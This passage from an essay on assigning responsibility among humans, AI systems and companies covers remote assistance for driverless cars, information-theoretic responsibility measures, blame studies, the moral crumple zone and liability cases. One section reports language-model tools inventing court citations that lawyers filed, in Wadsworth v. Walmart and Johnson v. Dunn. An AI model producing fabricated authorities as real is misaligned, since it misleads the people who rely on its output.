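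NHTSA says the defect could make a car slow or stop for a school bus and then pass it. The January 12 event fits that description, but the car restarted after a remote assistant had answered a question about the scene. If the answer caused the restart, an update that only improves how the software recognises school buses would not have prevented it. Waymo would also need to change the question, what the assistant sees, the assistant's training, or how much weight the software gives the reply. If the cars in the other incidents drove on without human input, the fault lies with the software and the people who tested it. NTSB's account mentions remote assistance only for January 12, so the number of incidents of each kind is unknown.

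The public also doesn't know how often driverless cars need this help. Senator Edward Markey asked Waymo, Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla and Zoox how often their remote operators intervene. All seven refused to disclose it, according to School Bus Fleet. Without that number, nobody outside Waymo can tell what share of questions get a wrong answer like the one in Austin.

Markey's report also found that Waymo was the only one of these companies to use remote operators overseas, and that a substantial share of its operators had no US driver's licence. Neither fact explains the Austin error by itself, since the assistant was in Michigan and a licensed driver can still misread a screen. Perhaps more importantly, the report found that the lag between car and operator varied widely among the companies, and that each company decided for itself how much was unsafe. Markey has urged NHTSA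 to investigate further and is drafting legislation to regulate remote operators.

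## How much the human caused and how much the human is blamed

The remote assistant in Austin gave a one-word answer, and software controlled the rest of the trip. The answer was wrong, and the car passed the school bus. Working out how much the answer changed the outcome is partly a mathematical problem, and researchers have proposed several methods. Experiments can test whether people would blame the assistant in proportion to that effect, and the results so far suggest that they might not.

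### How much the automation leaves undetermined

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, set out a measure of the human's causal share in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. They start from entropy, which in information theory measures how uncertain an outcome is. The entropy of a yes-or-no outcome is 1 bit if both answers are equally likely, and 0 if one of them is certain. Douer and Meyer take the uncertainty about what the whole system will do, and ask how much of it remains for someone who already knows everything the automation has measured and decided:

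$$\mathrm{Resp}(Z)=\frac{H(Z\mid Y_1,\ldots,Y_m,Y_a,Y_s)}{H(Z)}$$

Here $Z$ is the action that takes effect, $Y_1$ to $Y_m$ are the automation's measurements, $Y_a$ is its analysis of them and $Y_s$ is the action it selects. $H(Z)$ is the entropy of the action, and the numerator is the average entropy left once the automation's variables are known. The model assumes nothing else in the system adds noise, so any remaining entropy comes from the person. The score ranges from 0, when the automation's variables fully determine the action, to 1, when they give no information about it.

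If the automation gives a single recommendation $Y$ and a person then decides, the formula shrinks to $H(Z\mid Y)/H(Z)$. Take the compressor operator who sees only "normal" or "shut down", and suppose the screen shows "shut down" in half of all cases. (In a real plant it would be far fewer, but half makes the arithmetic easy.) The operator departs from the advice 2% of the time, evenly in both directions. The machine then stops in half of all cases, so $H(Z)$ is 1 bit, and the remaining uncertainty is

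$$H(Z\mid Y)=-0.02\log_2 0.02-0.98\log_2 0.98\approx 0.14$$

The operator's score is therefore about 0.14. If the operator departs from the advice 20% of the time, it is about 0.72.

Douer and Meyer apply the model to a hypothetical weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the decision to engage to a person. The person and the automation each observe a different property of the object, and a rational person combines both observations. If the automation is more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from non-targets, by a standard measure of sensitivity, the person's score falls below 0.2. If it is three times as good, the score is close to zero, although the person still makes every decision to engage. Douer and Meyer conclude that a policy of keeping a human in the loop can be misleading.

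The operator's values can raise the score. An operator who considers a wrong engagement much worse than the designers did will follow the automation less, even if the automation classifies better than the operator does. When the automation was three times as sensitive as the operator, a large difference between the operator's values and the designers' raised the score from under 0.1 to between 0.4 and 0.5.

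In the same model, a person in the loop and a person on the loop can have identical scores. Both choose between engaging and aborting with the same information, and they differ only in which choice requires them to act. This result depends on ignoring time and assuming that the person always responds, so Baum and Laux's distinction between a gate and a switch still matters.

Some evidence suggests that the model describes real behaviour. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) reports an experiment in which people made decisions with automated aids of differing quality. Their measured responsibility was mostly close to the model's prediction, and they judged their own marginal contribution quite accurately. An operator who tells an investigator "I just did what the screen said" may therefore be giving a fair estimate, but unlike the participants,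 an operator facing dismissal has a motive to say this.

### What the score leaves out

The score rises as the operator disagrees with more of the automation's recommendations, up to half of them, whether or not the disagreement is sensible. The next table still assumes that the screen shows "shut down" half the time.

| Operator | Departures from the AI's advice | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Follows every recommendation | 0% | 0 |
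| Corrects every AI error, with an AI that is wrong in 0.1% of cases | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| Departs at random once in 50 cases | 2% | 0.14 |
| Departs at random once in 5 cases | 20% | 0.72 |
| Ignores the screen and tosses a coin | 50% | 1 |
| Always does the opposite | 100% | 0 |

An operator who corrects every error scores close to 0, while one who tosses a coin gets the maximum score. An operator who always does the opposite of what the screen indicates scores 0, because their action is perfectly predictable from the screen. The score therefore can't establish how well someone performed or whether they were at fault. A low score isn't a defence either, since a lifeguard who is needed once a summer contributes little on average but still has to intervene on that occasion.

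The score also depends on how often the AI gives each recommendation. If the AI recommends "shut down" in only 1% of cases and the operator still departs from 2% of each kind of recommendation, the score rises from 0.14 to about 0.74. About two-thirds of all shutdowns would then go against the AI's recommendation. Two operators who depart from recommendations equally often can therefore get very different scores, so we can learn little about operators by comparing scores between plants.

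The result is an average over many decisions made under constant conditions. Douer and Meyer intend it mainly for designers comparing arrangements before anyone uses them. But in the compressor example, conditions changed when the maintenance department bought a different bearing, and an investigator wants to explain what happened on one night.

### Whether a different act would have changed the outcome

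For a single event, an investigator can ask whether the harm would have happened if this person had acted differently. A structural causal model makes this counterfactual question precise by using a set of equations, each giving one variable (such as the state of the bearing) in terms of its causes and background noise. The investigator keeps the noise consistent with what happened, replaces one equation, and recalculates the rest. If the new equation has the operator press the stop button in the eighth hour, before the bearing breaks up, the compressor survives. The failure that night therefore depended on the operator's omission, even though the operator's average score might be 0.14.

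More than one person's act can be decisive for the same outcome. Douer and Meyer describe an earlier measure that gives a person a score of $1/(N+1)$, where $N$ is the smallest number of other changes needed to make that person's act decisive. Suppose two operators watched the compressor and neither stopped it. If either could have stopped it alone, each omission was decisive, so $N$ is 0 and each operator scores 1. If the compressor stops only when both press their buttons, one other change is needed to make each omission decisive, so $N$ is 1 and each operator scores 1/2.

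Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, choose a different comparison. In the system they study, an AI decides alone when it is confident and passes uncertain cases to a person. They compare this with a system in which the person decides everything. The blameworthiness of adopting the mixed system, $a$, in place of the human-only one, $a'$, is the increase in the probability of a bad outcome, $\phi=1$:

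$$\delta(a,a')=\max\{0,\;P(\phi=1\mid M^{a})-P(\phi=1\mid M^{a'})\}$$

where $M^{a}$ and $M^{a'}$ are the causal models of the two systems. They allow a discount if the mixed system saves money or time.

One way to assign responsibility for an individual error is to ask whether the person deciding alone would have made it too. If not, the error counts as avoidable, and responsibility goes to the AI and to whoever designed the mechanism that decides which cases a person sees. If so, the error counts as inevitable, and responsibility goes to the person if the AI passed the case on, and to the AI and the designer if it didn't.

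They demonstrated the method on chest X-rays labelled as pneumonia or normal. No doctors took part; a stronger image classifier stood in for the doctor and a weaker one for the AI. The system made 158 errors. Of these, 73 were avoidable, 83 were inevitable errors in cases that the AI handled without the simulated doctor, and 2 were inevitable errors in cases that it passed on. By their rule, the simulated doctor was responsible for only those 2.

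Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the rule isn't purely causal. Passing the 83 cases to the simulated doctor would have changed nothing, because the doctor would have got them wrong too. They hold the designer responsible anyway, arguing that a properly designed AI should ask for help when it might be useful. The treatment of the other 2 errors is also debatable, because a doctor who misses what any equally skilled doctor would miss has caused an error but isn't necessarily at fault.

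Their comparison is still useful for the compressor. An investigator can ask whether the operator would have stopped the machine without the AI and with the vibration trace still on the screen. If so, the decision to replace the trace with one word contributed to the loss, and the operator's failure to press the button seems much less likely to be the whole explanation.

### Why longer exchanges are easier to explain and harder to attribute

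Counterfactual tests work best when the person did one thing. They are harder to apply after a long exchange between a person and the software, where Chiodo and colleagues see a trade-off between explaining a system and assigning responsibility for its output.

They treat the AI's computation as a black box. If a person only approves the result, there is one large box between the decision to use the AI and the decision to accept its output. Each question the person answers along the way splits the box into smaller ones, and an investigator can read the questions and answers. This record helps explain the output better, but the harm could now come from any of the answers or from the computation between them.

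Suppose the compressor has a conversational assistant. It asks the operator a dozen questions, including whether anyone has changed the bearing, when the vibration began to rise, and whether a spare machine is available. It then recommends running until morning, and the bearing fails at midnight. The log shows that the assistant took the new bearing into account, which the word "normal" could not have shown, but it doesn't show which answer decided the recommendation.

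The difficulty of tracing a failure to particular answers depends on the software's design. If the software asks the operator a dozen fixed yes-or-no questions, an investigator can rerun it with one answer changed, then with two. Changing each answer in turn takes 12 runs, changing each pair takes 66, and trying every combination takes 4,096, which a computer can handle. If each answer determines the next question, changing the third answer may lead to questions the operator was never asked, and the investigator has to guess the operator's replies. Many language models can also give different outputs for the same input, so each test needs repeating.

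Chiodo and colleagues' claim that the trade-off is unavoidable therefore seems right for open-ended conversations but too strong for fixed questionnaires, where good records and a saved copy of the software could recover much of the lost attribution.

When one person approves an AI's recommendation, the log records who pressed "confirm" and when. This makes that person the easiest to name as responsible, even if they had no information except the recommendation and their ResQu score is zero.

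### Blame when a driver and a car both fail

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, asked members of the public to judge hypothetical crashes that killed a pedestrian, in which a human and a machine shared control of the car. One was the primary driver, and the other monitored the driving and was supposed to correct mistakes.

Each participant read two stories. In one, the primary driver was on a safe course and the monitor wrongly swerved into the pedestrian, so only the monitor made a mistake. In the other, the primary driver was heading for the pedestrian and the monitor failed to intervene, so both made mistakes. Participants rated on a 100-point scale how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death. The blame and causation ratings did not differ significantly, so the researchers combined them.

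When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed a human and a machine about equally. In the first study, of 786 people, the average rating was 87 for a human who wrongly intervened and 84 for a machine that did. When both drivers made a mistake, participants blamed the machine less. The second study, of 779 people, also included cars with a single driver, which makes it easier to see how large this effect is.

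| Who controlled the car when nobody avoided the pedestrian | Average rating for the human | Average rating for the car or its maker |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 75.7 | 36.3 |
| Human driving, machine monitoring | 72.8 | 48.5 |
| Machine driving, human monitoring | 70.2 | 59.5 |
| Machine alone, human as passenger | 32.6 | 75.6 |

Adding a machine monitor lowered the human driver's rating by about 3 points, while adding a human monitor lowered the machine's by about 16. A manufacturer that puts a person in the driving seat to supervise may therefore get considerable protection from public blame, but the machine's presence protects the person very little.

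Perceived competence doesn't explain this protection, because participants rated the human and the machine about equally competent, whether before or after reading about the accident. A machine monitored by a second machine also received more blame (68) than one monitored by a human (57), although the cars did the same thing. Awad and colleagues leave the reason open, but one possibility they raise is that people are unsure what it means to blame a machine.

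They suggest that juries might let manufacturers off too lightly after crashes of this kind, and that national safety rules may be needed to compensate. However, the participants were recruited from an online labour market and read short stories, whereas a jury hears evidence for days and deliberates. In a third study, of 973 people, the driver had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, and the difference in blame between human and machine disappeared. The difference seems to arise only when both make a clear mistake.

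A later experiment, reported in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022), found a similar preference for blaming the driver. The researchers gave each of 250 people one of five stories about a car that had driven itself well for a long time, then met an unfamiliar situation and required the driver to take over at once. The driver failed and the car crashed. The driver had been paying full attention in one story and was distracted in the other four, briefly or for longer, either by choice (looking for a podcast, reading the news) or because their mind had wandered.

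Participants rated a distracted driver's awareness about 31 points lower than an attentive driver's, and linked lower awareness to less ability to take control. But the driver's distraction made no significant difference to how responsible they held the driver for the crash. They rated the vehicle's responsibility about 65 points below the driver's, and the manufacturer's about 56 points below. A driver whose mind had drifted during a long, dull trip got about as much blame as one who had chosen to read the news.

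Beckers and colleagues consider this unreasonable, because the automation itself makes drivers less able to respond. But they asked about "responsibility" in a broad sense that covered legal, causal, moral and role responsibility. Some participants may have meant only that watching the road was the driver's job, even if they thought nobody could do it well. The finding that the length of the distraction made no difference is also weak, because in the published description of the longer mind-wandering, the driver was still inattentive for only "a few seconds".

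People sometimes blame machines more than humans. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) compared automated vehicles with human drivers in situations of varying difficulty. Participants took difficulty into account for both, but blamed the automated vehicles more in every kind of situation. This conflicts with the nearly equal ratings Awad and colleagues found for a human and a machine driving alone. It doesn't contradict their finding about shared control, because these vehicles had no human monitor to take some of the blame.

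### Mock jurors and doctors who used AI

When an AI advises a doctor, its advice leaves a record that a jury can compare with what the doctor did. Researchers at Brown University gave more than 1,300 people an account of a radiologist who missed an abnormality on a scan. Participants considered the radiologist more culpable if an AI had found the abnormality, according to the university's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Michael Bernstein, the study's lead author, said that missing something the AI found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it with no AI involved.

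AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants who learned the AI's error rates were less harsh on radiologists who had disagreed with it. A hypothetical example shows a possible reason. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the AI flags 45 of those along with 95 healthy scans. Only 45 of its 140 flags, about a third, are correct, so a radiologist who dismisses a flag is usually right. A juror who hears only about one wrongly dismissed flag would have trouble seeing that.

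A follow-up changed only the order of work. An AI had flagged a brain scan as abnormal, and the radiologist wrongly concluded that there was no bleed. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% of jurors found the radiologist at fault when told that the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when told that the radiologist had read it twice. The second reading is some evidence of care, so the jurors had a reason to treat the two cases differently. But a hospital often decides how many readings its radiologists have time for, and a manager who cuts the second one to save money may expose the radiologist to more of the blame.

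Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) describes earlier work by the same research group, which found that jurors were less likely to hold a radiologist liable for a missed finding if the AI had missed it too. The jurors seem to have treated the AI's agreement like a colleague's second opinion. In the driving experiments, human monitors were not blamed less when the machine made the same mistake, perhaps because a monitor's job is to catch the machine's errors, whereas a radiologist's is to read the scan.

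Experiments on treatment gave similar results. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a physician who accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation and harmed the patient. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The patient had ovarian cancer, and the AI recommended either a standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision as the physician.

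The averages are easier to interpret if arranged by the dose the patient received.

| Participants | Standard dose, AI in favour | Standard dose, AI against | Non-standard dose, AI in favour | Non-standard dose, AI against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 US adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

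Among US adults, the AI's support raised the rating of either dose by about 0.4 points. Among German adults, it raised the rating significantly only for the standard dose. German physicians were the most forgiving overall, but they judged a colleague who gave a non-standard dose significantly more harshly when the dose went against the AI's advice than when it followed it. (One of the physicians' averages appears in the paper as 60.07, presumably a misprint for 6.07.)

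Tacconelli and colleagues also conclude that when the AI recommended the non-standard dose, participants judged accepting and rejecting it equivalently. But their test treated gaps of up to half a standard deviation as equivalent. For the US adults, that is about 0.8 points, more than any gap in the US row of the table. Many people failed the attention checks or did not finish, and the US analysis kept only about half of those who started.

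If real juries react similarly, an unsure doctor has a personal reason to agree with the AI, because an error looks more reasonable afterwards if the doctor followed the AI than if the doctor overrode it. That incentive would reinforce automation bias, and it would be strongest when the AI is wrong and the doctor has some doubt, which is when the doctor's independent judgement is most needed.

### The moral crumple zone

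The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish proposed the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who is blamed when a system they barely controlled fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In Elish's metaphor, the operator protects the technology, or the company behind it, by taking the blame.

One of Elish's cases is the crash of Air France flight 447, which many people blamed on the pilots. In an explanation quoted in *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), she places the main causes in the interaction between the pilots and the automation, an interaction that no certification process covers. The autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way that its certification recognised, so the pilots were the only part left that could have malfunctioned.

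Kroll and colleagues extend the argument to workplaces that adopt AI. They write that an organisation can avoid examining whether a tool suits a job by leaving its use to the professional judgement of its staff. In their example, a medical chatbot recommends drugs that should not be taken together, and the nurse "whose job has become the human in the loop" is blamed, rather than the chatbot, for not catching the error. Naming the nurse as the human in the loop shifts the blame to them without necessarily giving them more time or information. Kroll and colleagues compare this to early factories, whose owners and machine designers blamed injuries on careless workers until safety engineers began building guards into the machines.

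The driving experiments support part of this. People blamed a machine less when a human shared control, and in Beckers and colleagues' study they did not reduce the driver's blame when the driver had less ability to act. But the blame the machine lost did not shift to the human monitors, who were blamed slightly less than a human driving alone. And when only the machine made a mistake, participants blamed the machine. The experiments suggest that a human's presence reduces the machine's blame, which protects the manufacturer, but they don't show that it increases the human's.

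The mock-juror studies fit the nurse's case less well. Participants were more lenient toward doctors who had followed an AI's advice, even though the patient was harmed. A radiologist who missed something the AI had found received more blame, but the AI was right, so this was not blame for an AI failure.

These studies can't rule out what Kroll and colleagues describe, because their questions were about the doctor's conduct and they did not measure whether blame moved away from the hospital or the developer. A nurse may also get less benefit of the doubt than a doctor, especially for a dangerous drug combination that a standard reference lists. And much of the blame in a hospital comes from managers and disciplinary boards, who have their own reasons to look no further than the nurse. The strongest evidence for the moral crumple zone still comes from case studies, which show that it happens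 but not how often, because researchers tend to choose cases in which an operator took the blame.

### Operators at fault and duties knowingly accepted

Some operators deserve much of the blame they get. The crumple zone metaphor can obscure this if people use it to treat every blamed operator as a victim of the system.

Kroll and colleagues and Chiodo and colleagues both discuss the Uber crash of March 2018, in which a self-driving test car with a safety operator at the wheel killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide. According to Chiodo and colleagues, who draw on the NTSB's investigation, the software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but misclassified her for the next 4.1 seconds. It warned the operator only 0.2 seconds before impact, which is about the minimum time a person needs to react. Uber expected its operators to hover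 their hands over the wheel and a foot over the brake for the whole trip, and the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes when it crashed.

The operator had also been looking down since about six seconds before impact, allegedly at a phone. The operator's job was to watch the road, and they could see it and brake, so they had more control than the term "crumple zone" suggests. Uber's designers knew, or could have learned from decades of research, that people supervise badly under such conditions, but looking at a phone on the job would still be unreasonable.

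Chiodo and colleagues make an exception for operators who were deliberately malicious or seriously negligent, and someone could argue that their own example falls under it. Even then, they say, designers remain responsible for building in checks on how the operator behaves. Their objection in the Uber case is largely that the company escaped responsibility, which holds whatever the operator did. Blaming the operator does not rule out blaming Uber. Similarly, the NTSB named the driver's failure in each BlueCruise crash and still told Ford to change its software.

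Professional duty raises a harder problem, because the person may have done nothing careless. Pilots, radiologists and nurses accept responsibility for outcomes they only partly control, and in return they receive training, authority and often good pay. Patients have an interest in having a named person answer for their treatment. On this view, a nurse who agrees to check a chatbot's recommendations can't later blame the chatbot for a mistake, since the nurse agreed to catch its mistakes.

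How strong that reply is depends on what the nurse accepted. Chiodo and colleagues cite four conditions for effective oversight, from a 2024 paper by Sterz and others: the overseer needs an adequate understanding of the system, the self-control to act on their own judgement, the power to intervene, and intentions that match the purpose of the oversight. The hospital controls much of the nurse's understanding of the system and power to intervene. If it told the nurse which kinds of error the chatbot makes, allowed time to look up each combination, and let the nurse refuse without penalty, the nurse took on a duty that a competent person could perform. It would then be fair to hold the nurse to account for missing a combination.

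If the hospital added checking the chatbot to the nurse's already full shift and said only that the chatbot was very accurate, the nurse's agreement shows little more than a wish to keep the job. The nurse should still explain what happened, because others may have no other way to learn that the check was impossible. Most of the blame belongs to whoever decided that the nurse's signature would make the chatbot safe to use.

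## Who is held liable under each arrangement

A nurse can lose a job just by being blamed. Someone held liable may also have to pay money, lose a professional licence or go to prison, but first somebody has to show that a legal rule applies to the facts. Five routes to liability matter most when an AI system is involved, and most legal systems have some version of each.

### Five legal routes

A person is negligent if they owe others a duty of care, fail to take reasonable care, and cause harm as a result. US courts sometimes decide what was reasonable with the Learned Hand formula, named after the judge who proposed it. As Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, explains, a party is negligent if it skips a precaution when

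$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the burden of the precaution, $P$ the probability of harm without it and $L$ the size of the loss. Suppose a simple vibration switch would cost the compressor plant $2,000 a year and remove a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss. The expected loss is $10,000 a year, so leaving out the switch is negligent. Now suppose that watching the traces of all forty machines without a break would take twelve extra staff at $60,000 each. That costs $720,000 a year to avoid an expected loss of $400,000. The formula wouldn't fault the plant for not hiring them, or its one operator for failing to do the work of thirteen.

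Under employer's liability, an employer pays for harm that its employees negligently cause at work, even if its managers did nothing wrong. The employer can also be negligent itself, for instance by giving one operator too many machines. Under product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defective product, often without proof that anyone was careless. Regulators can fine a company or suspend its permit, sometimes before anyone is hurt. A criminal conviction requires stronger proof than a claim for damages, and usually a culpable state of mind such as recklessness.

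| Route | Who usually answers | What someone has to prove | Arrangement that brings it forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence of the user | The operator, driver or professional | The user failed to take reasonable care | In the loop and on the loop |
| Employer's liability | The deployer | An employee was negligent at work | In the loop, on the loop and remote assistance |
| Product liability | The provider or manufacturer | A defect caused the harm | Out of the loop, and on the loop when the design made supervision harder |
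| Regulatory penalties | The company holding the permit | The company broke a rule | Out of the loop |
| Criminal charges | Mostly individuals | An offence, usually with a culpable state of mind | On the loop and in the loop |

These routes can be pursued together, so having a person at the controls doesn't prevent a claim against the manufacturer. But it gives prosecutors and claimants an individual whose conduct is easy to describe. Without that person, they have to find fault in a design or a company procedure. Companies do face criminal charges in such cases, though sometimes for what they did afterwards. Cruise, for example, agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report about its San Francisco crash.

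### The safety driver in Tempe

After Uber's self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. The original charge, negligent homicide, was more serious. A court could reclassify the conviction from a felony to a misdemeanour if the driver completed probation.

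The authorities said the driver had been watching a television show streaming on a phone. The defence said the show was playing on a personal phone on the passenger seat while the driver read a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone. If the defence was right, Uber's messages might have been an underlying cause of the distraction. The NTSB attributed the distraction to the personal phone.

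Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of neighbouring Yavapai County, handled the decision about Uber because the local prosecutor's office had previously worked with the company. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but gave no reasons. She returned the case to the local office and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen, since the video of the collision probably misrepresented the scene.

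The NTSB was much more critical of Uber. It named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but it also listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers, and lack of adequate measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to a poor safety culture. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of the organisation's actions and decisions, according to ISHN. Uber had deactivated the car's automatic emergency braking and was relying on the driver to intervene. The defence also pointed out that Uber had put the driver in the car without a second employee.

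Polk's decision is consistent with these findings, because a prosecutor needs an offence that the evidence can prove and the NTSB does not. It is usually easier to prove that one person looked away from the road than that a company's weak procedures amount to a crime. Uber reached a civil settlement with Herzberg's family, but only the driver got a criminal record.

At the sentencing, the prosecutor said that the driver "had one job and one job only". That is a good reason to hold the driver liable, but Uber had also chosen to depend on the driver doing that job, after turning off one of the few safeguards that could have worked when the driver failed. The defence asked for six months of unsupervised probation, arguing that Uber should share the blame. The judge imposed a longer and stricter sentence, and no court ever tried the question of Uber's criminal responsibility.

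### A jury divides the fault

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury held both the driver and the manufacturer responsible. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot was a Level 2 system, so McGee was supposed to supervise it. He dropped his phone, reached down for it, and went through a stop sign at 62 mph. His car hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo.

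The evidence against McGee was strong. According to the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), he admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. At 62 mph, he would have covered that distance in about 11 seconds, roughly three times as long as he needed to respond and stop. He was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's 45 mph limit for such roads. He understood that the car would not stop for signs, but testified that he had expected it to stop for a parked car.

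Tesla also had evidence that McGee was misusing the system. During the three months he owned the car, Autopilot recorded 23 "strikeouts", its response to repeated inattention. He often got round them by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and turning Autopilot on again. On his final trip he had already received one strikeout and five audible warnings. Tesla did not give him extra training or significantly restrict his use of the feature. In the owner's manual, Tesla told drivers to use Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, only on highways and limited-access roads, but the software let McGee use it on a two-lane rural road.

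The plaintiffs alleged three design defects: Autopilot worked on roads it was not designed for, the car checked for hands on the wheel but did not use a camera to check the driver's attention, and it did not brake automatically for hazards outside its lane. They also argued that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do. On August 1, 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025).

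| | Jury's figure | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for the death of Benavides Leon | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Compensation for Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | About $243 million |

McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Punitive damages are meant to punish and deter, so the jury imposed them on Tesla alone. To impose them, it had to find clear and convincing evidence of gross negligence or intentional misconduct.

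Tesla (2025) asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, arguing that McGee alone had caused the crash. It said that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that none had all the features the plaintiffs' experts wanted. The experts had conceded that McGee could have dropped his phone and crashed without Autopilot, and that blocking Autopilot on that road would not have stopped him from accelerating. One of them, Mary Cummings, had no study showing that the name "Autopilot" confused drivers.

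These points weaken the case against Tesla but don't defeat it. If the strikeout on the final trip had locked Autopilot until the next day, McGee would have been steering the car himself, and people are probably less willing to search the floor for a phone when doing so would let the car leave its lane. Nobody can prove that he would have watched the road. But the jury only had to decide whether a defect more likely than not contributed to the harm, and a lockout that a driver could cancel by shifting into Park is at least some evidence of a defect.

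What was normal in 2019 is also disputed. After a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the NTSB recommended that six carmakers limit systems like Autopilot to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to sense whether drivers were paying attention. Tesla did not respond. It maintained that NHTSA had rejected the recommendations, but NHTSA later concluded that Autopilot's controls had not ensured that drivers paid enough attention.

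Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida. The plaintiffs told the court the jury had heard enough evidence that Autopilot misled McGee and was defective, according to a September report (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On November 9, Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the judgment (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

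On appeal, Tesla argues that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensation it owes after the driver's 67% share is deducted. Tesla's share is $42.6 million, so the cap would be about $128 million, well below the punitive award. Three times the full $129 million would be $387 million. If Tesla is right, the more blame a jury puts on the driver, the less it can award in punitive damages against the manufacturer. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits punitive damages to $42.6 million, and that Florida law allows none in this case. Marquette University Law School (2025) warned soon after the verdict that it might not survive an appeal, or that a court might reduce it.

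### Lawyers who signed without checking

Lawyers who use AI to write court documents are in the loop because a document has no legal effect until a lawyer files it. In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports its legal arguments or that there is a serious case for changing the law. A lawyer can therefore face penalties for citing a court decision that a language model invented.

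In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a case in Wyoming, a lawyer asked his firm's in-house AI tool to add case law to a motion. Eight of the nine cases it supplied did not exist. In February 2025 the judge fined him $3,000 and removed him from the case. Two colleagues whose signatures were also on the motion had not checked it, and the judge fined each of them $1,000.

The fines are small, but the reasoning makes a moral crumple zone defence hard to sustain. Anyone with access to a legal database can look up a citation in a minute or two. The lawyers had the training, authority and means to catch the error, and using the AI did not cut them off from any information they needed. The radiologists and control-room operators in earlier examples often had much less information.

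An Alabama case, *Johnson v. Dunn*, shows that the employer doesn't always share the penalty. A lawyer added citations from ChatGPT to two motions without verifying them. In July 2025 the judge publicly reprimanded him and two colleagues, disqualified all three from the case and referred them to the state bar. She did not sanction their firm, because she found that it had acted reasonably to prevent this kind of misconduct. The argument for penalising a firm would be much stronger if its quotas left lawyers no time to check citations.

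### Driverless cars and the missing defendant

Hanson Bridgett points out that a truly autonomous truck will have no human driver to bear two-thirds of the fault, as McGee did. Traffic law has the same gap, because most offences are written for vehicles with a driver. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket.

California had already passed a law to deal with this. Since July 1, 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company that holds its permit. The company has to report the notice to the state's DMV. Unlike a speeding ticket, the notice carries no fine. But the DMV, which can restrict or suspend a permit, learns about violations that injured nobody. A series of notices about school buses, for example, would show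 a repeated fault.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further and reassigns the driver's legal duties. Its standard for authorised vehicles is a level of safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. The Act distinguishes three parties:

- **The user in charge** sits in the vehicle and could take control, but isn't driving while the automated feature is on.
- **The authorised self-driving entity** is the company that takes responsibility for how the vehicle drives itself.
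- **The licensed operator** oversees journeys with no user in charge, and has to detect and deal with problems during them.

While the automated feature is driving, the user in charge is immune from offences that arise from how the vehicle is driven, such as speeding or dangerous driving. They remain responsible for other things, such as insurance and the vehicle's condition. If the vehicle asks them to take over and gives them enough time, they become responsible for the driving when that time runs out, even if they have not responded.

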